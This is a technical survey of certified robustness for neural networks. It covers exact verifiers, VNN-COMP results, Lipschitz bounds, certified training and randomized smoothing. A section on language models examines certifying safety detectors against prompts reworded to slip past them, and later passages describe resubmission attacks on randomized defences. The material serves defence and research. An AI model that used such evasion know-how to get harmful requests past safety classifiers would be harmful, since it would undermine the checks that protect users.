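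Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat certification as a logic problem. The solver looks for an x in [−1, 1] with g(x) ≤ 0, and if it can show that none exists, the prediction is robust. It assumes that certain neurons are active or inactive and checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If the constraints conflict, it can record which assumptions caused the conflict and avoid combining them again. In g, the first neuron is inactive only if x ≤ 0 and the second is active only if x > 0.5, so a solver that tries both assumptions together can rule out that combination. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, takes this approach and uses bounds on the network to detect conflicts early.

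The strongest current tools combine several of these ideas. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the leading entries in this annual contest have converged on linear relaxation inside branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, optimises the slopes of its lower lines and builds the assumptions made at each split into the bounds. It also adds linear constraints that exclude fictitious values, and it can use a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

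### Why exact certification is NP-hard

If the perturbation set leaves the state of n neurons undetermined, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. A good search rules out most of them without checking each one, but no known method can do so for every network. According to *Verification Taxonomy*, an online guide to the field, the 2017 paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues on the verifier Reluplex proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in the worst case.

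ReLU networks can encode logic problems such as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that turns such formulas into networks with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs.

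A 3-SAT formula can be encoded in a ReLU network with one neuron per clause and two per variable. Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause "p or q or not r", a neuron computes ReLU(r − p − q), which for inputs of 0 and 1 equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if they are all zero. Inputs such as 0.5 could also achieve this without being truth values, so two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and the second output sums these differences. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is then a satisfying assignment. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any ReLU network has such an input would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

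NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not restrict verification to networks below a certain size. The 2025 competition included 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and three verifiers solved them all. Difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on how many neurons the perturbation set leaves undetermined and how loose the bounds are at those neurons. A small perturbation set leaves most neurons fixed, even in a very large network. The tool ReluSplitter makes a property harder to verify by rewriting the network to compute the same function with fewer fixed neurons.

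Approximating the true radius is also hard. Li and colleagues report a theorem that, unless P = NP, no method that runs in time polynomial in the network's size can guarantee to certify any constant fraction of the true radius. Fast methods may do well on particular networks, but the radii they certify can be far too small on others.

### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP gives the best public evidence of what this means in practice. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, most of which have had a single graphics processor in recent years. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six of the 2025 benchmarks. "Undecided" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample within the time limit.

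| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
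| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min at most, on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved greatly, as results on the ACAS Xu networks show. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, and the benchmark checks safety properties of the advice the networks give to pilots. In the original study, verification took anywhere from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

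The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but left three eighths of the instances undecided on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 properties, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The transformer benchmark allows changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel, and the attention mechanism uses non-linear operations other than ReLU. Its designers had already made the transformers easier to verify by giving them only two or three layers each, few attention heads and a simpler form of normalisation.

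Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, about 95%. This rate overstates what it can do with large networks, because 1,080 of the instances come from the tiny sentence classifiers. But the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks understate how many ordinary test images it could certify, because the α,β-CROWN team designed them and removed the images that basic linear relaxation could already verify.

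The scores also need careful interpretation. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported that 190 of the 200 instances were robust, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so their results conflict on at least 19. When the organisers rescored the results with a small tolerance for rounding errors in counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. One of NNV's methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees.

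α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The main track had grown to 3,373 instances with combined time limits of 132 hours, but VGG-16 was still the largest network. Second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. When Li and colleagues first surveyed the field in 2020, they put the reach of exact methods at networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so exact methods have advanced well beyond that. They are still far from large language models, which have billions of parameters.

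### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Instead of analysing a finished network, a developer can build one whose sensitivity is known in advance. A function h has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Ld. If h is the score gap, then for any altered input x′,

$$h(x') \;\ge\; h(x) - L\,\lVert x' - x \rVert,$$

which is positive as long as the distance is less than h(x)/L. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, with the smallest margin over all the rival classes. The ℓ2 radius of 1.5/√5 for the linear classifier in the first section is a special case, with L = √5.

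A simple bound on L for a network is the product of its layers' constants. A ReLU has constant 1, and a linear layer's constant for ℓ2 is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch any vector. In g, the first layer and the output layer each have constant √2, so the product is 2. The margin at x = 0 is 0.1, so the certified radius is only 0.05, even though g is positive everywhere. The steepest slope of g is 1, but using that value would only double the radius.

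The product grows quickly with depth. Ten layers that each stretch vectors by a factor of up to 3 have a product of 59,049, so the certified radius of an ordinary network is usually too small to be useful. A developer can avoid this by constraining every weight matrix during training so that it never stretches a vector, which keeps the product at most 1 at any depth. The difference between two class scores can then change by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

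Once such a network is trained, a certificate takes almost no extra computation, because the radius can be calculated from the scores of one ordinary evaluation. Li and colleagues rank general Lipschitz bounds as the loosest of the deterministic methods, but note that they can be tight for networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. An ℓ2 certificate gives a much weaker guarantee for ℓ∞ distance. Changing each of 3,072 inputs by ε moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 55ε, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is only about 1/55 as large as the ℓ2 radius. Developers concerned about ℓ∞ attacks can instead use layers designed for that distance.

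### Certified training

Li and colleagues report that exact methods can certify high robustness for small networks with strong empirical defences, while most incomplete methods cannot. Certified training is designed to produce networks that can be certified using bounds that take little compute.

It has the same goal as adversarial training, a low worst-case loss, but approaches it from the other side. The loss that an attack finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, whereas certified training computes an upper bound and minimises that. For an example with true class t, a method such as IBP first computes an upper bound Δᵢ on how far the score of each rival class i can exceed that of t anywhere in B(x). The training loss is then

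$$\ln\left(1 + \sum_{i \ne t} e^{\Delta_i}\right),$$

which is the usual cross-entropy with the bounds in place of the actual score differences. The loss rises with every Δᵢ, so no permitted input can have a higher one.

If g is the margin between two classes, its true worst-case value of 0.1 gives a loss of ln(1 + e^(−0.1)), about 0.64. A gradient attack that starts at x = 0.8, where the gradient is zero, stays at g = 0.6 and gives a loss of 0.44. Training on that loss would miss the true worst case. IBP's margin of −0.4 gives a loss of 0.91, which would penalise the network for an attack that does not exist.

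Training reduces the IBP loss by changing the weights. Suppose it reduces the weight of the second neuron in g from 1 to w. The interval lower bound becomes 0.1 − 0.5w, which is positive once w is below 0.2. IBP can now certify the network, but the second neuron has lost most of its influence on the prediction, even though the prediction was already robust. Linear relaxation would require a smaller reduction, since its bound is 0.1 − 0.25w, which is positive once w is below 0.4. In real networks, IBP training affects all the weights in this way, and Mao and colleagues use this effect to explain why the networks lose so much ordinary accuracy.

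In experiments, training methods based on IBP have consistently outperformed those based on tighter relaxations, even though tighter bounds might be expected to produce better networks. Mao and colleagues cite work by Jovanović and others that attributes this to tighter bounds responding to changes in the weights in more complicated ways, which makes the training loss harder to minimise.

By 2023, the leading methods all combined IBP with adversarial training to recover some of the lost accuracy. SABR, for example, uses an attack to select a small box inside the perturbation set and propagates only that box. The resulting training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the worst case may lie outside the box. The certificates are still valid, because a sound verifier computes them after training, over the full perturbation set.

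## Probabilistic certificates by randomized smoothing

Deterministic verifiers track an attacker's possible changes to the input through every layer of a network, which for most large networks takes too long or gives bounds too loose to be useful. Randomized smoothing instead returns the class that the network predicts most often on noisy copies of the input. A simple statistical argument, which applies to any network, makes this vote robust to small changes in the input. Computing a certificate only requires running the network on many noisy copies, but the certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

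### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, which becomes the base classifier of the scheme. The smoothed classifier g is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In words, g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and outputs the class that f returns most often.

The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. For a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 194, while the certificates cover attacks of length about 1. An attack that small barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote much.

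The certificate applies only to g. The classifier f may still be fragile, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the voting scheme.

### Deriving the radius

Suppose we know only that the base classifier f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and each other class with probability at most p_B. An attacker then moves x to x + δ. Cohen and colleagues derive the certified radius by finding the classifier that satisfies these bounds and is least likely to return A on noisy copies of x + δ.

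Let X = x + η be a noisy copy of the original input and Y = x + δ + η a noisy copy of the altered one. The base classifier assigns class A to some region of the input space, and X must land in that region with probability at least p_A. Of all the regions that meet this requirement, the worst is the one where Y is least likely to land.

To build the worst region, start with the points where the density of Y is lowest relative to the density of X, and keep adding points in that order until X lands in the region with probability p_A. For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of the densities at a point z is

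$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{2\,\delta^{\top}(z - x) - \lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

$$S = \{z : \delta^{\top}(z - x) \le \sigma\lVert\delta\rVert\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\}.$$

Here Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below u, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

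No other region does better for the attacker. Let t be the density ratio at the boundary of S, and let R_A be any region in which X lands with probability at least p_A. Points of R_A outside S have a ratio above t, and points of S outside R_A have a ratio of at most t, so

$$P(Y \in R_A) - P(Y \in S) \;\ge\; t\,\big[P(X \in R_A) - P(X \in S)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

This is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

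Moving the centre of the noise by δ brings it closer to the boundary of S by ‖δ‖, or ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. After the attack, class A therefore still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The same argument in mirror image gives each rival at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as the first quantity exceeds the second, which holds whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

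With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius is tight. For any change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes. This worst-case classifier is linear, and for a two-class linear classifier smoothing gives the exact radius. The linear classifier from the first section had an ℓ2 radius of about 0.67. With σ = 0.5, about 91% of noisy copies of the input stay in class A, and the formula again gives 0.67.

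For other base classifiers, the true radius of g can be much larger than R. For example, a classifier with one input might return class B between −0.613 and 0.613 and class A everywhere else. With σ = 1, about 54% of noisy copies of x = 0 land in class A, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving x in either direction makes class A more likely, so no attack of any size can change the smoothed prediction. The certified radius is smaller than the true one because the formula uses only p_A and p_B, which do not describe the shape of the regions.

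### The earlier bound from differential privacy

The first certificates of this kind came from research on privacy. A randomised computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the distribution of its outputs. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If M is a randomised classifier that outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each class, their condition is that for every permitted change from x to x′ and every set of outputs O,

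$$P(M(x) \in O) \le e^{a}\,P(M(x') \in O) + b,$$

where a and b are small numbers that depend on the amount of noise. They prove that no average class score can then fall or rise by more than a similar factor. The prediction is robust if the average score of the top class exceeds e^{2a} times that of every rival, plus (1 + e^{a})b.

Lecuyer and colleagues applied this to a large image network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They describe it as the first certified defence they know of to scale that far. They could also add the noise after the first layer, provided they limited how much that layer could amplify a change in its input. Bai Li and others then proved a stronger bound using information theory.

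Both bounds were loose. Suppose σ = 1 and f returns the top class for 80% of noisy copies and a single other class for the rest. Lecuyer and colleagues' bound then gives a radius of about 0.24, while the tight formula gives 0.84.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the candidate.
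2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many land in the candidate class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is valid with probability at least 1 − α over the noise draws, where α = 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the lower bound for p_A. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because a class that wins a small sample may have won partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its probability. If the first step picks the wrong class, the procedure will usually abstain. The radius formula in the last step sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to one rival. Cohen and colleagues found that this is close to what usually happens, so the simplification usually reduces the radius only slightly.

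The lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. If the classifier assigns k of n noisy copies to the candidate class, the bound is the success probability p for which k or more successes in n trials would have probability α. When all n copies are assigned to that class, this probability is pⁿ, so the bound is α^{1/n}. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.99993.

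The table shows what the procedure returns for σ = 0.5.

| Copies in the candidate class, of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.499 | abstains |
| 80,000 | 0.796 | 0.41 |
| 95,000 | 0.948 | 0.81 |
| 99,999 | 0.99991 | 1.87 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The last row gives the largest radius the procedure can certify with this number of samples. Even if f returned the same class for every possible input, so that no attack could succeed, the certified radius would be only 1.91. This limit rises very slowly with more samples, to about 2.17 with a million and 2.5 with about 24 million.

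More noise raises the limit faster, because the limit is proportional to σ, but it also makes the images harder to classify. The next table gives the percentage of 500 sampled ImageNet test images that Cohen and colleagues' smoothed networks classified correctly and certified at each ℓ2 radius.

| σ | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
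| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros arise because sampling cannot certify a radius above 0.95 for σ = 0.25 or 1.91 for σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy falls from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0, even though many images may well be robust at that radius.

### Why it scales and what it costs

The radius formula holds for any f, and the sampling procedure only has to run f and count its outputs. Smoothing therefore works with networks of any size and architecture, and its running time is the number of samples multiplied by the time for one evaluation. In Li and colleagues' survey, smoothing was the only approach that scaled to the full ImageNet, while the fast deterministic bounds scaled to Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version.

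Smoothing also avoids the loss of capacity that certified training causes. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a small network that another group had trained for deterministic ℓ2 certificates. A smoothed network of the same design had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, and a smoothed 110-layer network had higher certified accuracy at every radius. They attribute the first result to the deterministic training method, which had pushed many weights to zero.

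Certification is slow. With 100,000 samples, it took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A developer can certify a test set in advance, but the deployed classifier also has to take a vote for every prediction. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure, which returns a class without a radius, needs far fewer samples. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, reached 65% accuracy and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, it took about 15 seconds and abstained on 1%. Most of the abstentions at 100 samples were on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong. Even with 100 samples, a prediction takes at least 100 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

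An attacker can also cause the prediction procedure to abstain. A perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave the vote almost tied, and a procedure that uses few samples will then often abstain. The certificate guarantees only that the attacker cannot make another class win.

### Denoisers and diffusion models

Certifying a large radius requires f to classify very noisy images consistently. Ordinary networks cannot do this because they were not trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with Gaussian noise added. They recommended using the same σ for training and certification, but Nandi and colleagues later found that this is not always best. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 1.00, reducing σ to 0.80 for certification raised the average certified radius from 0.492 to 0.531 and slightly improved ordinary accuracy.

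Training a new network for each noise level takes a lot of compute, which is harder to justify when a good classifier already exists. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as the practical way to avoid training from scratch. In this method, each noisy copy passes through a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, before it reaches the existing classifier. The radius formula holds for any base classifier f, so it still applies when f is the denoiser and classifier combined.

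A better denoiser gives larger certified radii because the classifier labels more of the noisy copies correctly. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing Gaussian noise in many small steps, are a natural choice because they are already trained for the task that smoothing requires. In 2023, Carlini, Tramèr and others combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier in this way, without retraining either. The denoiser adds running time to each of the 100,000 evaluations, and it does not raise the limit that the number of samples sets on the radius.

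### Limits in high dimension

The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. As with the Lipschitz certificates in the previous section, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, where d is the number of input values. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 1/388, which is two thirds of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who changes every value by one level.

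Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, would require a certified ℓ2 radius of about 12.2 on a 224 × 224 colour image. With 100,000 samples, the noise level σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so a radius of about 1.74 is enough. But Cohen and colleagues' highest certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 was 14%. Adversarial training had about 44% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, though that figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

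Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. For ℓ1, which measures the sum of the changes, this turned out to be right, and Nandi and colleagues note that uniform noise is the best choice. For ℓ∞, several papers published in 2020 proved that no choice of noise solves the problem:

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a broad class of noise distributions that treat every input value independently and identically. The largest ℓp radius that any of them can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/d^{1/2 − 1/p} for p above 2, which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. Uniform noise within an ℓ∞ ball does worse, with an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/d.
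- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution. If the noise guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of size ε for every base classifier, its variance in 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to dε². In a large enough image, the noise therefore drowns out the content.
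- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) covers all smoothing methods that use only the probability of the correct class under noise. None of them can certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d.

All three results concern certificates that have to hold for every base classifier with the observed vote, so one way to avoid them is to collect more information about f. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* cites a method that does this and certifies larger radii but is about 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists two other proposals, reducing the dimension of the input before smoothing and sampling from a second noise distribution, but reports little work on solutions compared with the theory of the problem.

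*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that ℓ2 certificates also weaken as the input dimension d grows. It cites a theorem by Wu and colleagues that limits the certified ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a given share of the noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a typical length of σ√d, so for large d the limit stays at about 5σ. It shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as d grows.

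Larger images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the σ and twice the ℓ2 radius with no loss of accuracy, because the classifier can average each 2 × 2 block of pixels and recover the smaller image with the original amount of noise. Since √d also doubles, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Extra resolution therefore does not weaken the ℓ∞ guarantee as long as σ grows with it, but the guarantee was already very small for the low-resolution image.

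### Smoothing for language models

Gaussian noise is unsuitable for text because text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers instead smooth text by randomly masking or replacing tokens, and they measure attacks in ℓ0, the number of tokens the attacker changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies safety detectors this way. Such a detector scores how likely a prompt is to be harmful, from 0 to 1. The attacker tries to reword a harmful prompt so that it gets past the detector.

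Their bound comes from the same worst-case argument as the Gaussian one. Suppose each token is replaced by a mask with probability β, and the attacker has changed m tokens. A masked copy of the original prompt could also be a copy of the altered prompt only if the masks hide all m of those positions, which happens with probability β^m. In the worst case, the detector does all its missing on these shared copies. If its average score over masked copies of the original is p_A, then the average score for the altered prompt is at least

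$$p_A - (1 - \beta^m).$$

With β = 0.1 and a detector that gives every masked copy of the original the top score, the guaranteed score is 0.1 after one changed token, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the detector raises an alarm at an extremely low average score. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, equivalent to flagging a prompt if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. At this threshold and β = 0.1, masking can certify at most four changed tokens.

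They tested detectors built from four language models released in 2023 and 2024 on 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with a million samples and 99% confidence per request. The table gives the average number of changes, anywhere in the request, that they could certify.

| Detector | Tokens, with random replacement | Tokens, with random masking | Characters, with random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
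| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Estimated limit of meaning | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The last row gives Chen and colleagues' own estimate of how many changes a request can undergo before it may stop being harmful. The requests are short, and removing a few key words is often enough to make one harmless. By this estimate, the certificates for GPT-4o cover almost all the changes that would leave a request harmful.

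The choice of threshold weakens this result considerably. On a set of representative cases, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average certified radius to zero. Chen and colleagues chose the low threshold by checking it against harmless prompts, but did not independently measure its false-alarm rate. The method would also take a lot of computation, since the detector has to process tens of thousands of noisy copies to detect a score near the threshold.

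Many known attacks append text to the request. To model this, Chen and colleagues fixed the first ten tokens, appended padding, and applied the noise to all later tokens, with β = 0.25. For Llama-3-8B, they certified an average of 6.57 changed tokens with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. These certificates cover replacements within the padded text but not insertions or deletions, so they do not guarantee that the detector withstands any added string of six tokens. The attacks in the same paper used 20 tokens.

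Long prompts are harder to certify. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate of how many tokens could change before the request lost its meaning rose from 2.12 to 14.60, but the average number of changes they could certify with random replacement at β = 0.25 rose only from 1.06 to 6.62. They calculate that no detector could have certified an average above 7.96 with this kind of noise. They attribute most of the gap between the certified average and the estimated limit to the noise, which replaces every token with the same probability and therefore often removes the words that make a request recognisably harmful.

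## How certain each kind of guarantee is

A smoothing certificate has a stated chance of being wrong, usually 0.001 per input, which takes little extra computation to reduce. A deterministic certificate has no such stated chance, but deterministic methods are less safe than this suggests, because most of their proofs describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, which deployed networks do not. The word "probabilistic" is also confusing, because researchers use it both for guarantees that cover the worst case and for guarantees that don't.

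### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

In randomized smoothing, chance enters through the certifier's own sampling. The claim covers every input within the radius R, and α limits the probability that unlucky noise draws led the certifier to make a false claim:

$$P_{\text{noise}}\big(\text{the certifier returns } R, \text{ but } g(x') \ne g(x) \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } R\big) \le \alpha.$$

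An attacker cannot make the certificate more likely to be wrong by searching harder, because the certifier draws its noise independently of the search. Unless the certifier overestimated p_A, g has no adversarial example within the certified radius.

Other researchers use the word for a claim about most perturbations. Webb and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate how often a network errs on randomly perturbed inputs. Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train networks to be right on all but a small share of perturbations. If x′ is a random member of the perturbation set, the claim is that

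$$P_{x'}\big(f(x') = f(x)\big) \ge 1 - \rho.$$

The linear classifier from the first section satisfies this with ρ = 0.01 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.55, because the successful attacks fill only one corner of the permitted square, 0.46% of its area. An attacker who knows the weights can choose a perturbation in that corner and succeed every time. The claim is useful against accidental disturbances such as sensor noise, but gives no protection against someone who chooses the perturbation.

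Smoothing also starts from a share of random perturbations, p_A, but its worst-case argument turns this into a claim about every small perturbation.

The third use concerns the network's random initial weights. Some proofs about very wide networks, including those behind certain poisoning certificates, hold with high probability over these weights. If the proof holds for the weights drawn, the certificate covers every perturbation in the set. Widening the network makes failure less likely, but extra sampling by the certifier does not.

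The claim about most perturbations is the only one that doesn't cover the worst case. The other two are about every perturbation, and the probability is the chance that each claim as a whole is true.

### Failure probability across a test set

If a developer certifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. On average, false certificates therefore inflate certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

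The true number is probably well below ten. A certificate is false only if the lower bound on p_A is too high and some perturbation within the resulting radius changes the prediction. For many base classifiers, the true radius is larger than the one the formula gives. With 100,000 samples, the bound also never exceeds 0.99993, so the certifier cannot overstate p_A for any image whose true value is higher than that.

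Some uses need all the certificates to hold at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so setting α = 10⁻⁷ for each image keeps the probability of any false certificate among the 10,000 to at most 0.001. This reduces the certified radius only slightly. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the radius falls from about 1.91 to about 1.80 if all the copies agree, and from 0.414 to 0.409 if 80,000 agree. The developer could instead keep the radius of 1.91 by taking 2.3 times as many samples. For a joint guarantee over a million images, with α = 10⁻⁹ each and 100,000 copies per image, the maximum radius is still about 1.77.

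None of this requires the failures to be independent. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) points out that a developer can draw the 100,000 noise patterns once and reuse them for every image. Each certificate's failure probability is unchanged, and the expected number of failures stays at ten or less, but the failures may come in clusters.

Selective reporting breaks the guarantee. If a developer certifies the same image 1,000 times with fresh noise and keeps the largest radius, the chance that at least one run overestimated p_A can reach 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

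### Attackers who query repeatedly

The certificate applies to g, which takes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A deployed system uses perhaps 100 copies, with fresh noise each time, so it can give different answers to the same input. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can keep resubmitting that input to try to get one.

An attacker can defeat a randomised defence by repeating an attempt until it succeeds. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If the system classifies an input correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, it classifies all N attempts correctly with probability p^N. For p = 0.99 and N = 100, this probability is about 37%. The attacker needs no gradients or knowledge of the model.

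To measure the effect, Lucas and colleagues ran a base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. They compared ordinary smoothing with a version that resets the random seed before every prediction so that it always uses the same noise. As the number of attempts grew, the accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell below that of the fixed-noise version at every vote size tested, including the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues used. But with a fixed seed, an unlucky noise pattern gives the same wrong answer every time.

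Repeated queries help an attacker more when the vote is close. Suppose σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.948, so the certified radius is 0.81, and all the other votes go to one rival. If the attacker moves the input by 0.4, class A still wins at least 79% of noisy copies, and the rival wins a 100-copy majority vote less than once in a billion attempts. If the attacker moves it by 0.8, class A may win only 51% of copies, and the rival then wins about 38% of the 100-copy votes. Repeated queries are therefore a serious threat near the edge of the certified radius and for images whose vote was close before the attack.

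Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is close, which keeps the probability of returning a wrong class below a chosen level. If that level is 0.001 per query, an attacker who makes 1,000 queries may have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A level of 10⁻⁶ reduces this to 0.1%, but requires more samples or more abstentions. Storing past answers would not help much, because the attacker can change one pixel by one brightness level to trigger a new vote.

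Fixing the seed stops the resubmission attack but invalidates the certificate, because the sampling argument assumes that the noise is independent of the input. An attacker who knows the fixed noise patterns can search for an input on which they give a misleading vote. In theory this should make the fixed version easier to attack, but Lucas and colleagues found that PGD did about equally well against the fixed and random versions once the vote used five or more copies. They conclude that the empirical robustness of smoothing comes from combining many predictions rather than from unpredictability.

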